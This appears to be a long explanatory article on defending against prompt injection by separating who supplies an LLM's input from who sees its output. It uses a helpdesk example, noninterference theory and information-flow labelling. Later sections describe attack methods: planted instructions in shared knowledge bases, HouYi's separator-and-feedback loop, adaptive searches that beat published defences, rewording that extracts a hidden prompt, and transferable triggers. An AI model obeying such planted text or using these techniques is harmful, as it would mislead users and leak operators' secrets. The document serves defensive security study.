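# Separating those who write the input from those who read the output, as a defence against prompt injection

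## Prompt injection and the question of who reads the answer

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model then follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of the company that runs the software or the person using it. The harm depends heavily on whose text can reach the input and who sees the output, which have little to do with the model itself. Someone who talks a chatbot into a silly answer has usually spoiled only their own conversation, but an attacker whose text enters a stranger's conversation can misinform that stranger or do worse harm.

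Designers can keep an attacker from seeing whether an injection worked, or keep the attacker's text from influencing anyone else's answers. Neither measure makes the model itself harder to manipulate.

### One prompt, several authors

An application rarely sends a user's question to the model alone. It puts the question into a longer prompt, only part of which the user sees. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* (August 2023) gives the example of a service that answers questions about people's reading tastes. When a user asks for Jim's favourite book, the software turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches a database for stored sentences with similar numbers. It finds one that names *The Hobbit*, combines it with the developer's instructions and the user's question, and sends the resulting text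 to the model, which replies with the title. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets engineers supply fresh facts without retraining the model. It also means that a short prompt can have three authors: the developer, the user, and whoever wrote the sentence about Jim.

A language model has no separate slots for instructions and data. It takes in one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside the model, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

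Developers label the input to modern chat models with role tags, which mark the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools such as a web search. They train the models to obey the operator first and to treat tool output as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover the tag from that activity. They then wrapped real user messages in the tags for tool output. Writing style affected the probes' results more than the tag did. Across four models, the probes gave a 76 to 88 per cent probability that the text came from a user, and never more than 20 per cent that it came from a tool.

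Attacks succeeded more often when the same measure was higher. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent (a model that can act through software tools) send out a private file after reading a web page. The attack worked 2 per cent of the time where the planted command registered least as user text, and 70 per cent where it registered most. They probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep the tags more distinct.

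In the common design, all tokens share one form of internal representation, whatever their source. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved that such a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless its architecture enforces a split between control and data. Part of the argument is that a finite set of training examples cannot guarantee how a model will behave across the endless ways of phrasing the same command. The theorem does not rule out a model that resists nearly every attack.

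### A risk that remains

David C wrote the NCSC post to warn against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance what counts as a command, so that no input can become one. Language models have no equivalent, David C argued, so prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and organisations should treat it as a residual risk, one that remains after every sensible precaution. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its powers. It advises designers to concentrate on ordinary, predictable code that limits what the system can do when the model goes wrong, and adds that if the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

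Better models have not changed this. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, reports that frontier models are harder to manipulate, but that attackers with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of them. In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim advice on agents, ahead of formal guidance. According to Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the agency told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model, and to give agents in higher-risk settings access only to what the task requires.

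Limits of this kind usually govern tools, files and network connections. They can also govern who may write to the model and who may read its output, and ordinary code can enforce those limits.

### Who writes and who is harmed

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies prompt injection attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants them in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the primary user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection when most attackers were individuals attacking their own sessions. It demonstrated attacks through retrieved text on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Usage still varies, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses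 "prompt injection" only for the third-party kind.

"Direct" and "indirect" describe the route the text takes. Three more terms help describe who can harm whom. A *producer* is anyone whose text can reach the model's input, with or without an account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email that makes an email-monitoring agent download malware. The sender is a producer, and so is anyone who writes a product review that a shopping assistant reads. A *receiver* is anyone who sees the model's output or an effect of it. A *tenant* is a customer or organisation that shares an application with others and expects its data to stay separate from theirs.

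NVIDIA's 2023 post is the natural starting point for considering producers and receivers together, although it does not use those words. NVIDIA began with the simplest case, which involves only a user and an application. An injection there can only alter the response that goes back to the user. Usually the user is also the one who injects the prompt, as in jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own content rules), and then "the impact is reflected back to them". The injection does not affect other users' prompts.

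A database can carry one user's injected instruction into another user's answer. Suppose the people who use the book service enter their preferences in a free text field, and one of them enters an instruction to name *The Divine Comedy* for everyone. When somebody later asks what Sonia Young enjoys, the search returns both her genuine record, which lists Sherlock Holmes, and the planted entry, and the service answers *The Divine Comedy*. NVIDIA called this stored prompt injection and warned that an attacker with enough access to the database could affect any or all of the application's users. In a medical service, the planted text might recommend a dangerous dose.

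The post argues from how the parts connect, using an invented example and no measurements. An injection rebounds on the person who wrote it only if the application does nothing except answer. Three months later, NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* showed a direct injection that made an application run the attacker's code on its host machine, and noted that an injection can have consequences for future users.

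NVIDIA's 2023 remedy has held up less well than its diagnosis. NVIDIA recommended sanitising whatever enters the database, as developers do against SQL injection, a comparison David C later called dangerous. Length limits and a strict format may be enough for book titles, but they are much less useful for emails, where a useful message can take any form and an attacker can rephrase a command endlessly. In October 2025, NVIDIA's attack-testing team still listed broad write access to retrieval databases among the serious weaknesses it commonly found, and conceded in *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* that it is hard to remove. If an assistant summarises a person's email, anyone who can email that person can write to the database. The team suggested keeping external emails in a separate source, or letting users choose between their own documents, their organisation's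 and everyone's, which would restrict whose text the assistant uses without changing the text itself.

### A helpdesk, arranged three ways

Suppose a software company runs a helpdesk for its business customers, including two tenants, A and B. Each files support tickets, and neither should see the other's. A staff member handles the tickets with the help of a language model that writes summaries. If A is malicious, what it can achieve depends on how the company connects the customers, the staff member and the model.

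The company might offer a chatbot that builds each prompt from its own instructions, the customer's question and that customer's earlier tickets, and returns the answer only to that customer. With this *per-user isolation*, a user's input can affect only that user's own output. Customer A can try a hundred injections without changing customer B's answers. But because A sees each result, A has full *confirmation*, meaning knowledge of whether an injection worked, so the prompt must contain nothing that A may not see. NVIDIA's November 2023 post advised developers to assume that a sufficiently motivated attacker can read everything in the prompt template. It also warned against relying on a user identity passed to the model as text, because an injection can then impersonate someone else. The code that fetches tickets has to check A's login itself. Isolation between accounts also doesn't protect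 against text that a customer brings in. If B innocently pastes a stranger's email into a ticket, the stranger becomes a producer for B's prompt.

Alternatively, customers fill in a form instead of using a chatbot, the model summarises each ticket, and only a staff member reads the summary. This is a *one-way arrangement*, in which the people who produce the input never see the output. An attacker can still plant text that makes the model mark a ticket as urgent or leave out an awkward detail, and the staff member may well believe the summary, but the attacker cannot see the output to check whether the planted text worked.

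Hiding the output from attackers helps less against an attack that already works than against one that still needs refining. David C thinks attackers will probably have to refine theirs, and recommends logging partly because failed attempts to use tools could reveal an attack in its early stages. But OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that succeeded in 50 per cent of tests. Someone with an attack like that could send several copies without ever seeing the results.

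The blindness is also easy to lose. A may learn how the summary came out from the staff member's reply, from a refund, or from an image in the summary that the staff member's browser fetches from A's server. Any route by which a model's output reaches an outsider is an *outbound channel*, and such channels have played a part in real incidents. The arrangement doesn't automatically protect B either. If the model summarises tickets one at a time, A's text cannot affect the summary of B's ticket, but a digest of the day's tickets puts both customers' words into one prompt. David C's post repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that would limit the damage: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model reading A's ticket would then be unable to issue refunds or open B's files.

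The third design is the one NVIDIA warned about. To save work, the company puts old tickets into a shared knowledge base, which the chatbot searches when answering any customer. Customer A files a ticket containing a hidden instruction. Weeks later, customer B asks a related question, the search adds A's ticket to B's prompt, and B reads an answer that A has influenced. This is *cross-user influence*, in which one user's input changes what another user receives. A is arguably better placed here than in either of the other designs because A is also a customer, and can check that the injection works by asking the chatbot B's likely question before B does.

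### What "input/output separation" means

Under per-user isolation, only the person who writes the input reads the output, whereas in the one-way arrangement that person never reads it. "Input/output separation" is a descriptive name for both and has no standard definition in the literature. The closest existing ideas are practical advice. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk based on NVIDIA's experience with deployed systems, Harang (2024) defined an attacker as anyone who can get content into a prompt, and told developers to know every place where data leaves the system, including logs. OpenAI holds that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Isolation also has a formal counterpart in noninterference, the property that changing one party's input never changes what another party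 observes.

Instruction-data separation is a different defence, despite the similar name. It tries to make the model treat some parts of a prompt as commands and the rest as information. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes two attempts. The instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues trains a model to resist conflicting instructions from less trusted sources, and StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, uses delimiters and special tokens to mark where each part came from. Such methods depend on the model respecting the distinction, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and warnings are useful but create no hard security boundary. Separating people works outside the model and prevents different harms. Suppose A's ticket contains no instruction,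 only the false statement that the company gives refunds for a full year. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still pass this on to B as a fact, whereas per-user isolation would keep it out of B's prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that adversarial data can do harm even when an agent follows no outside instructions. The staff member in the one-way arrangement most needs the model to tell commands from data, since A's ticket reaches that summary by design.

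## What the separation can guarantee in theory

Only a proof can establish that nothing customer A types can affect customer B, because the claim covers every possible input and failed attacks test only some of them. The proof requires a definition of what it means for one person to affect another. Computer scientists developed one in the 1980s for shared computers that held secrets, and it needs few changes to apply to a helpdesk built around a language model.

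### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called the property noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group can see. Their model is a machine with a state. Each command from a user may move the machine to a new state, and in every state each user sees some output. To test whether A interferes with B, take a sequence of commands from all the users and note what B sees at the end. Then delete A's commands, run the rest from the same starting state, and look again. Let w be the sequence, p(w) the sequence without A's commands, and view(w) what B sees after it. A does not interfere with B if

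view(w) = view(p(w)) for every possible w.

Changing A's input is equivalent to deleting it as a test. If two sequences of commands differ only in what A typed, deleting A's commands makes them identical, so B's view must be the same after both. A language model picks its words partly at random, so B may get different answers to the same question even when A does nothing. The equation must therefore compare probabilities, requiring that A's input not change B's chance of receiving any particular answer.

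Nobody can check every sequence of commands, but Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that makes it enough to check single commands. Machine states that look alike to B are placed in the same group. It is then enough to show that states in the same group give B the same output, that any command takes two states in the same group to states that also share a group, and that A's commands never move the machine into a different group. In the helpdesk, the last condition means that A's question must not alter anything B's future prompts draw on, such as a search index or a stored memory.

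Rushby contrasts noninterference with the older approach, access control, which lists who may read or change which files. A system can fully obey such a list and still be insecure. For example, the helpdesk's access list might stop A from opening B's tickets while A's words still reached B through a shared knowledge base.

Goguen and Meseguer allowed for systems with manual parts, so the staff member can be one of the users. They left out anything people learn outside the system. A designer who forgets that a refund shows up in A's bank account could therefore prove that A sees nothing, even though A would see the refund.

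### Who can affect whom

The possible influences in the helpdesk fit in a small matrix F, where F[u,v] is 1 if changing u's input can change what v observes, and 0 if it cannot. Only influence that passes through the model counts. If a web form repeats A's own words on a receipt, A's input changes what A sees, but A learns nothing from it about how the model reacted.

An attacker a gets no confirmation if F[a,a] = 0, and there is no cross-user influence if F[a,v] = 0 for every other user v. A cautious designer would want both conditions. If v ranges over everyone who receives anything from the system, including staff, together they make every entry in a's row zero. By definition, the company could then delete everything a writes and nobody would see a difference. The designer can't tell in advance which customer is the attacker, so the conditions have to hold for every customer, which makes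 the helpdesk useless to all of them.

The argument assumes nothing about the model, so it also applies to better models. An honest question has to change what somebody sees, and a dishonest question can take the same route. Every useful arrangement therefore leaves a 1 somewhere in the row, and the designer chooses where to put it. Per-user isolation gives up the first condition. The one-way arrangement keeps that condition and protects the other customers, but exposes the staff member.

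| Arrangement | Can A's input change what A sees? | What B sees? | What the staff member sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with per-user isolation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-way summaries, no replies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One-way summaries, staff member replies to each customer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One-way daily digest, staff member replies to each customer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chatbot with a shared knowledge base | 1 | 1 | 0 |

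B's row is the same with A and B exchanged. The entries for staff in the chatbot rows are zero if no employee reads the conversations, and the entry for B in the third row is zero if the staff member handles each ticket without regard to the others. Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users "invisible" if its members can see without being seen, which describes the staff member who never replies.

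Standard noninterference policies do not require F[a,a] = 0. Rushby defines a policy as a relation in which every user may affect their own view, which makes sense when the aim is to keep one user's secrets from another. A company could therefore prove that its customers never interfere with each other without proving anything about confirmation.

### Effects that pass through other people

The second and third rows of the table differ only in the staff member's reply, which completes a chain from A's ticket through the summary and back to A. With a digest, a similar chain runs from A's ticket to B. To fill in the matrix correctly, a designer has to draw an arrow for each direct influence and follow every path.

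This method is cautious because it treats every path as a flow, and Goguen and Meseguer complained that this produces many cases that cannot actually occur. Rushby describes how a path can be harmless if the intermediary consists of two isolated parts, one that only receives and one that only sends. A helpdesk could imitate this by having one employee read the summaries and set priorities while another answers from the original tickets. Even then, the priorities could affect how quickly A gets an answer, and A might notice.

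Most companies will want the staff member to read the summary and reply. This isn't noninterference because, as Rushby stresses, a ban on A affecting someone also covers effects through an intermediary. These companies need a weaker policy that lets A's input come back to A only through the staff member. Rushby's example is an encryption device, where messages must get from the private side to the network, but only through the encryption unit or, for the address headers, through a bypass. Goguen and Meseguer first formalised such policies incorrectly. Haigh and Young later found a definition that works by deleting only A's actions that have no later action by the intermediary.

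For the helpdesk, the weaker policy would forbid automatically sending A an email whose wording depends on the summary, but it would not limit what the staff member's own reply reveals. Rushby treats what the intermediary must do as a separate problem.

### How much one outcome reveals

A company might try to ration A's feedback by offering only a few standard replies. Suppose A can tell k outcomes apart. Let X be what the model did and Y the outcome A sees. The information that Y carries about X is

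I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is A's uncertainty about the outcome, measured in bits, and H(Y|X) is what would remain of it if A knew what the model had done. The second term is never negative. The first is largest when all k outcomes are equally likely, and then equals log₂ k. So A learns at most log₂ k bits per ticket. With three standard replies (a refund, a refusal and a request for details), that is about 1.58 bits.

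This limits A's ability to steal a long document, but it does little to stop A from learning whether an injection worked, which takes only one bit. If a refund comes only when the injection succeeds, two possible outcomes are enough to show this. If refunds sometimes come anyway, A learns less than one bit from each ticket, but A can send more tickets, and n of them can carry up to n log₂ k bits.

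*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example of how one-bit leaks can add up. In CaMeL, a defence by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model writes a program to carry out the user's task, and an interpreter checks each step as the program runs, stopping the run if it would break the security policy. Whether the run stops can depend on a secret, which leaks one bit. The loop that retries failed runs is outside these checks, so an attacker who can steer the retries could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. For example, 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values.

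If a model sorts an untrusted email into one of n fixed categories, and the rest of the program uses only the category, the sender can convey at most log₂ n bits to the rest of the program, which is three bits for eight categories. But the number of bits is a poor measure of harm. A dishonest customer may want only a refund, and the choice between "refund" and "no refund" is a single bit.

### Labels that follow the data

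Information-flow control can enforce the zeros in the matrix while a system runs. Ordinary code labels data, works out the label of anything the program makes from that data, and refuses operations that would break the policy.

An *integrity* label records whether data comes from a trusted source, and a *confidentiality* label records who may see it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a confidentiality label that is the set of permitted readers. A's ticket might carry the label {A, staff} and B's ticket {B, staff}.

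When a program combines data, the result gets a label, called the *join*, that respects the restrictions on every input. If the labels list who may read the data, the join is the intersection of those lists, so only staff may read a digest of the two tickets. If the labels track integrity, one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to append a file of medical studies from an outside database to the user's own clinical notes and send the result to a doctor. The merged file is untrusted, so an instruction hidden in the outside file gains no authority by being copied into it.

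Language models make this step hard to do precisely. In ordinary programs, code can often track each piece of data separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a language model mixes all its inputs, which makes the flows hard to separate. The safe rule is to give the model's output the join of all the labels in the prompt, so one stranger's email can make a long conversation untrusted.

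Before the system sends an answer or calls a tool, the code compares the label with the rule for that destination. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise project emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once that email is in the prompt, the context has low integrity, and the code blocks anything sent to an outside address, regardless of the model's output.

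Labelling only the data is not enough, because the branch a program takes also carries information. Suppose a program sends the word "rich" to an outsider if a customer's balance exceeds some threshold. The message reveals that the balance exceeds the threshold, even though it contains no part of the balance. The code must therefore label the branch as secret and apply that label to everything that happens inside it.

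Branches that the program skips are harder to handle. Garby and colleagues found that one can cause a leak in CaMeL. A variable starts out as true, and the program sets it to false only in a branch that it skips when a secret balance is high. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues' own system prevents this leak by halting any program that tries to change public data inside a branch that depends on a secret.

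In the helpdesk, these rules can stop the chatbot with the shared knowledge base from leaking. An answer to B that draws on A's ticket has the label {A, staff} ∩ {B, staff} = {staff}, so the code will not show it to B. If the company marks old tickets as readable by everyone, the confidentiality rules no longer block such answers, and the integrity rules have to protect B. The company could require every answer to B to rest only on the company's own text and B's. That would keep out A's planted instruction, but it would also keep out every useful ticket from an honest customer, leaving little point in a shared knowledge base.

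Designers therefore allow exceptions such as *endorsement*, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement is fairly safe for a category chosen from a short list, because a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A free-text ticket has so many possible versions that this bound is no help, so someone has to judge whether the ticket is fit to share.

### What researchers have proved

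Wu and colleagues built a system called f-secure, in which a model plans the steps and a separate, rule-based program carries them out. A security monitor controls which results the planner can read. If a user asks about company budgets and the search finds two trusted emails and one from a stranger, the planner receives only the first two. The planner can refer to an untrusted result by number, for instance to have another model summarise it, without reading the text.

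The proven guarantee, called execution trace non-compromise, is that if two situations have the same user request and the same trusted information, every possible sequence of steps has the same probability in both, however the untrusted information differs. The proof treats the model as a black box, so it still holds if the model changes. It assumes that the users and tools are honest and that the labels are correct, and it doesn't cover attacks that only stop something from working. This exclusion matters because the planner writes a new step whenever one fails, so an attacker who could reliably make a step fail would seem to have some influence over the plan.

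The theorem protects the choice of steps but not their content, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In the one-way helpdesk, A's ticket could not make f-secure issue a refund that nobody had planned. But the model that summarises the ticket still has to read it, so A can distort the summary, and the matrix entry for A's effect on the staff member stays at 1.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, also keeps untrusted data away from the planner, but only when reading it would change the conversation's label. It stores such data in a variable that the planner can pass on unread. If the planner needs information from the variable, a second model with no access to tools reads the contents and answers in a fixed format. This quarantine follows Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern.

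The confidentiality guarantee in FIDES, *explicit secrecy*, is weaker than noninterference. It covers secrets that pass into an output as data, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's steps. Costa and colleagues argue that explicit secrecy, combined with rules about which actions are permitted, stops most practical injection attacks. Garby and colleagues object that it is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as in programs that run code written by a model. It is also poorly suited to preventing confirmation, since an attacker often wants to know only whether the agent acted.

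Both f-secure and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so neither was designed to stop a customer who types an injection into their own chat. To use either in the helpdesk, the company would have to use a fixed instruction of its own as the request, such as "summarise this ticket", and treat the customer's words as untrusted data that a tool has fetched.

Garby and colleagues developed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value in the language has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A programmer can quarantine untrusted text within an ordinary program by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and having the model read the text there. They proved noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that run code the model has just written, and checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The proofs apply to the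 same interpreter that calls the model.

Their theorem allows a secret to leak in one way, by affecting whether a program finishes. Such a leak is hard to avoid when the defence works by halting programs. They also proved that this leak is limited, because the statistical distance between the results an observer could see under two different secrets is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. A program that always finishes therefore leaks nothing. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot open a route for secrets to escape. Endorsement can still let an attacker's text reach a sensitive tool, and the calculus does not stop a poorly written plan from endorsing too much.

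*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses Haskell rather than a new programming language. The model has to reply with a program, and the compiler checks the program's types before anything runs. A type can specify which effects a program may have, so the compiler rejects a program that would write to a file if its type does not permit that. One example policy forbids sending customer A's data to customer B. Another gives each customer a separate sub-agent with access only to that customer's data, which is per-user isolation written into the code. A sub-agent's restrictions must be at least as tight as those of the agent that started it.

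To control information flow, Zhou and colleagues reuse a Haskell library called LIO, which keeps one running label for everything a computation has read so far. After the computation reads a stranger's web page, it can no longer write to places that require more trusted input. This lets a program enforce the rule that David C repeated, that a model's privileges should fall to those of whoever wrote the text.

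All of these guarantees depend on people getting the labels and the policy right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the labels and the code that propagates them among the parts a system must trust, and adds that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what anyone intended. The guarantees also cover only what the proof describes. If a server processes A's and B's requests in one hardware batch, any influence between them happens below the level at which these systems attach labels.

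### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues explain this limitation by distinguishing two kinds of task. In a data-independent task, the same sequence of actions works whatever the data contains, as when an assistant forwards a named file. In a data-dependent task, the right action depends on the contents. For example, if a user asks an assistant to complete today's items on a to-do list, the assistant has to read the list to know what to do. A planner that never looks at the results of its tools can do only data-independent tasks.

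With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. Practical attacks got through when the policy checks were off, so keeping data in variables was not enough by itself. Selective hiding also allowed some of the work that cruder labelling forbids. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, the extra machinery lowered the completion rate by 6.3 per cent.

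Garby and colleagues ran an agent written in the LLMbda calculus on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. Part of the new agent's advantage comes from endorsement. When they removed endorsement in tests with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, the number of completed runs fell from 36 to 30.

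The agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking endorsement stops this attack, but it also stops the agent from paying a genuine bill that arrives as a file. The overall score is high partly because, in 97 of the benchmark's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never include. Planning before reading any untrusted data was generally enough to defeat these attacks.

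Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem with AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, where recent models resisted all 105 attacks without any policy. To test the policies, they assumed that every injection takes full control of the sub-agent, and replaced its whole prompt with the attacker's text. No attack succeeded with the policies in place, across four models with 735 attempts each, while up to 42 per cent succeeded without them. The policies also reduced the number of tasks completed under attack from 494–558 to 294–351, a reduction of 33 to 44 per cent depending on the model.

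Much of the loss is on tasks where an outsider's words have to determine what the agent does. The one-way helpdesk would probably lose less, because its model only writes summaries and the staff member takes the actions. The labels can show the staff member that a summary is based on untrusted text, but not whether the summary is accurate.

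## Experiments on attackers who can and cannot see the output

In the one-way helpdesk, customer A writes a ticket but never sees the model's summary of it. How much this protects the company depends on how much A needs to see the summary to get an attack working. Researchers have mostly studied attackers who can see the output separately from those who can't, using different models, goals and numbers of attempts, so comparing their success rates directly can mislead. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, because it tests an attacker with and without feedback. Removing the feedback cut the attacker's successes by about a quarter.

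### Reading the reply and trying again

*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents HouYi, an early tool that automates the feedback loop to attack applications through their public interfaces. The researchers had first tried known attacks on ten commercial products, with partial success on only two. Many of the products treated whatever the user typed as material to analyse, so they analysed commands instead of following them.

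HouYi starts by sending the application ordinary questions based on its documentation. A language model uses the answers to infer what the application is for, what questions it takes and whether its answers follow a format. HouYi then builds an injection from a normal-looking request, a separator meant to make the model treat the earlier task as finished, and the attacker's command. Another model call judges from the reply whether the injection worked. If it didn't, HouYi changes the request and the separator and tries again. Once an injection works, HouYi keeps both and swaps in the next command. An attacker who cannot see the replies cannot tell which combination to keep.

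The attack worked on 31 of 36 applications, including the note-taking service Notion. Three of the five where it failed used specialised models for narrow jobs such as storytelling or customer service. A fourth combined a language model with a text-to-speech model. The fifth, which Liu and colleagues call GamLearn, parsed, refined and reformatted the model's output before showing anything to the user. Such processing probably hinders an attacker because less of the injected answer gets through and the attacker has less to learn from.

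One of the ten products in the first trial was a tool that generates web pages. Its model seems to have been open to injection all along, but the attack looked promising only when the researchers also asked for the answer in a format the tool would display. Liu and colleagues did not run HouYi without its feedback step, so we cannot tell from the 31 successes how much it helped to read the replies.

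### Adaptive attacks on published defences

By 2025 many defences had good test results, but the tests often used fixed lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attackers, which propose candidate texts, score the results and use the most promising to write the next batch. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. StruQ, the delimiter-based defence, failed in every case tested.

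The attackers often needed few attempts. Nasr and colleagues allowed one attacker, an automated search, up to 800 queries on each of 80 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence had resisted all the fixed attacks, but the search beat it on 75 per cent of the tasks, with a median of 58 queries.

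These attackers saw much more than whether they had succeeded. Nasr and colleagues explain that a search given only a yes or no is essentially random, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt get the same answer. They therefore gave the search the target's output and a score from 1 to 10 from a second model. They also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. On the 29 scenarios that both the humans and the search attempted, at least one human succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent.

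Other work suggests that detailed feedback helps attackers. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained an attacking model and found that a learned score for partial progress mattered when successes were rare. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that attacks grew stronger when the attacker could see the target's reasoning.

One bit is enough to confirm that an injection worked, as the previous section explained, but it helps much less in finding one that works. A company that cannot hide the final outcome, such as a refund, therefore still gains something by hiding the summary and the model's reasoning. The gain is limited because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, some methods train an attacking model by reinforcement learning using only a yes or no from the target. But such training usually takes many attempts, which a helpdesk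 could notice.

### Nine defences over hundreds of rounds

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how long defences last against an attacker that keeps learning. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, into a chatbot's hidden prompt. An attacking model sent ten injections per round, read the replies and rewrote the five best attempts for the next round, while also trying new approaches. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

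A program scored each reply from 0 to 1. Each secret was worth 0.3, and the chatbot's name or a verbatim piece of the prompt added a little more. Deep and colleagues counted a score of 0.9 as a critical leak.

| Defence | Critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | By round 9 |
| Pattern matching and a classifier on the input | Round 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal credentials | Round 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | Round 84 |
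| Priority levels for instructions | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 rounds |
| All of the above together, with the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

A short test would have missed most of this. In the first 25 rounds, the rules at both ends of the prompt let through at most a fragment scoring 0.05. The attacker typically made almost no progress for a long time and then succeeded in a single round. In one case, the chatbot refused requests that used one name for its hidden instructions but partly answered a request that used another. The attacker built on the second wording, and the score rose from 0.05 to 0.90.

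The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the hidden prompt. Deep and colleagues tested it alone in three runs of 500 rounds each, a total of 15,000 attacks, and recorded no leaks. They give three reasons: the filter works the same way whatever the attacker has persuaded the model to do, it always gives the same result for the same reply, and it only has to detect a short list of secrets, whereas an input filter has to cover every way of asking for them.

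The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring program searched for much the same strings as the filter. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret could have passed the filter and still scored zero, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The other defences also worked better together than separately. With all of them on and the filter off, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, too low for the reply to have included a secret.

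The filter may also have helped by removing feedback, since the attacker could no longer see small leaks and build on them. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of blocking the secrets themselves. Such a filter is less useful for a one-way helpdesk, because A may want a misleading summary, and no fixed list of strings can identify one.

### Attacks tuned on another model

An attacker who cannot see the target's output can still prepare the attack elsewhere. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, automated the search for triggers, strings placed around a command to make the model carry it out. Let G(x) be the model's answer to a text x, c the attacker's command, T(c) the command with the trigger around it, and S(T(c)) the complete prompt after the application has added everything else. The ideal trigger satisfies

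G(S(T(c))) = G(c) for every command c and every prompt S.

The model behaves as if it had received only the command. The attacker does not need to know the application's task or how it arranges its prompt, because the trigger is meant to work in any application. Pasquini and colleagues searched for triggers on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their triggers worked about 95 per cent of the time on some of these models, including Llama-3.

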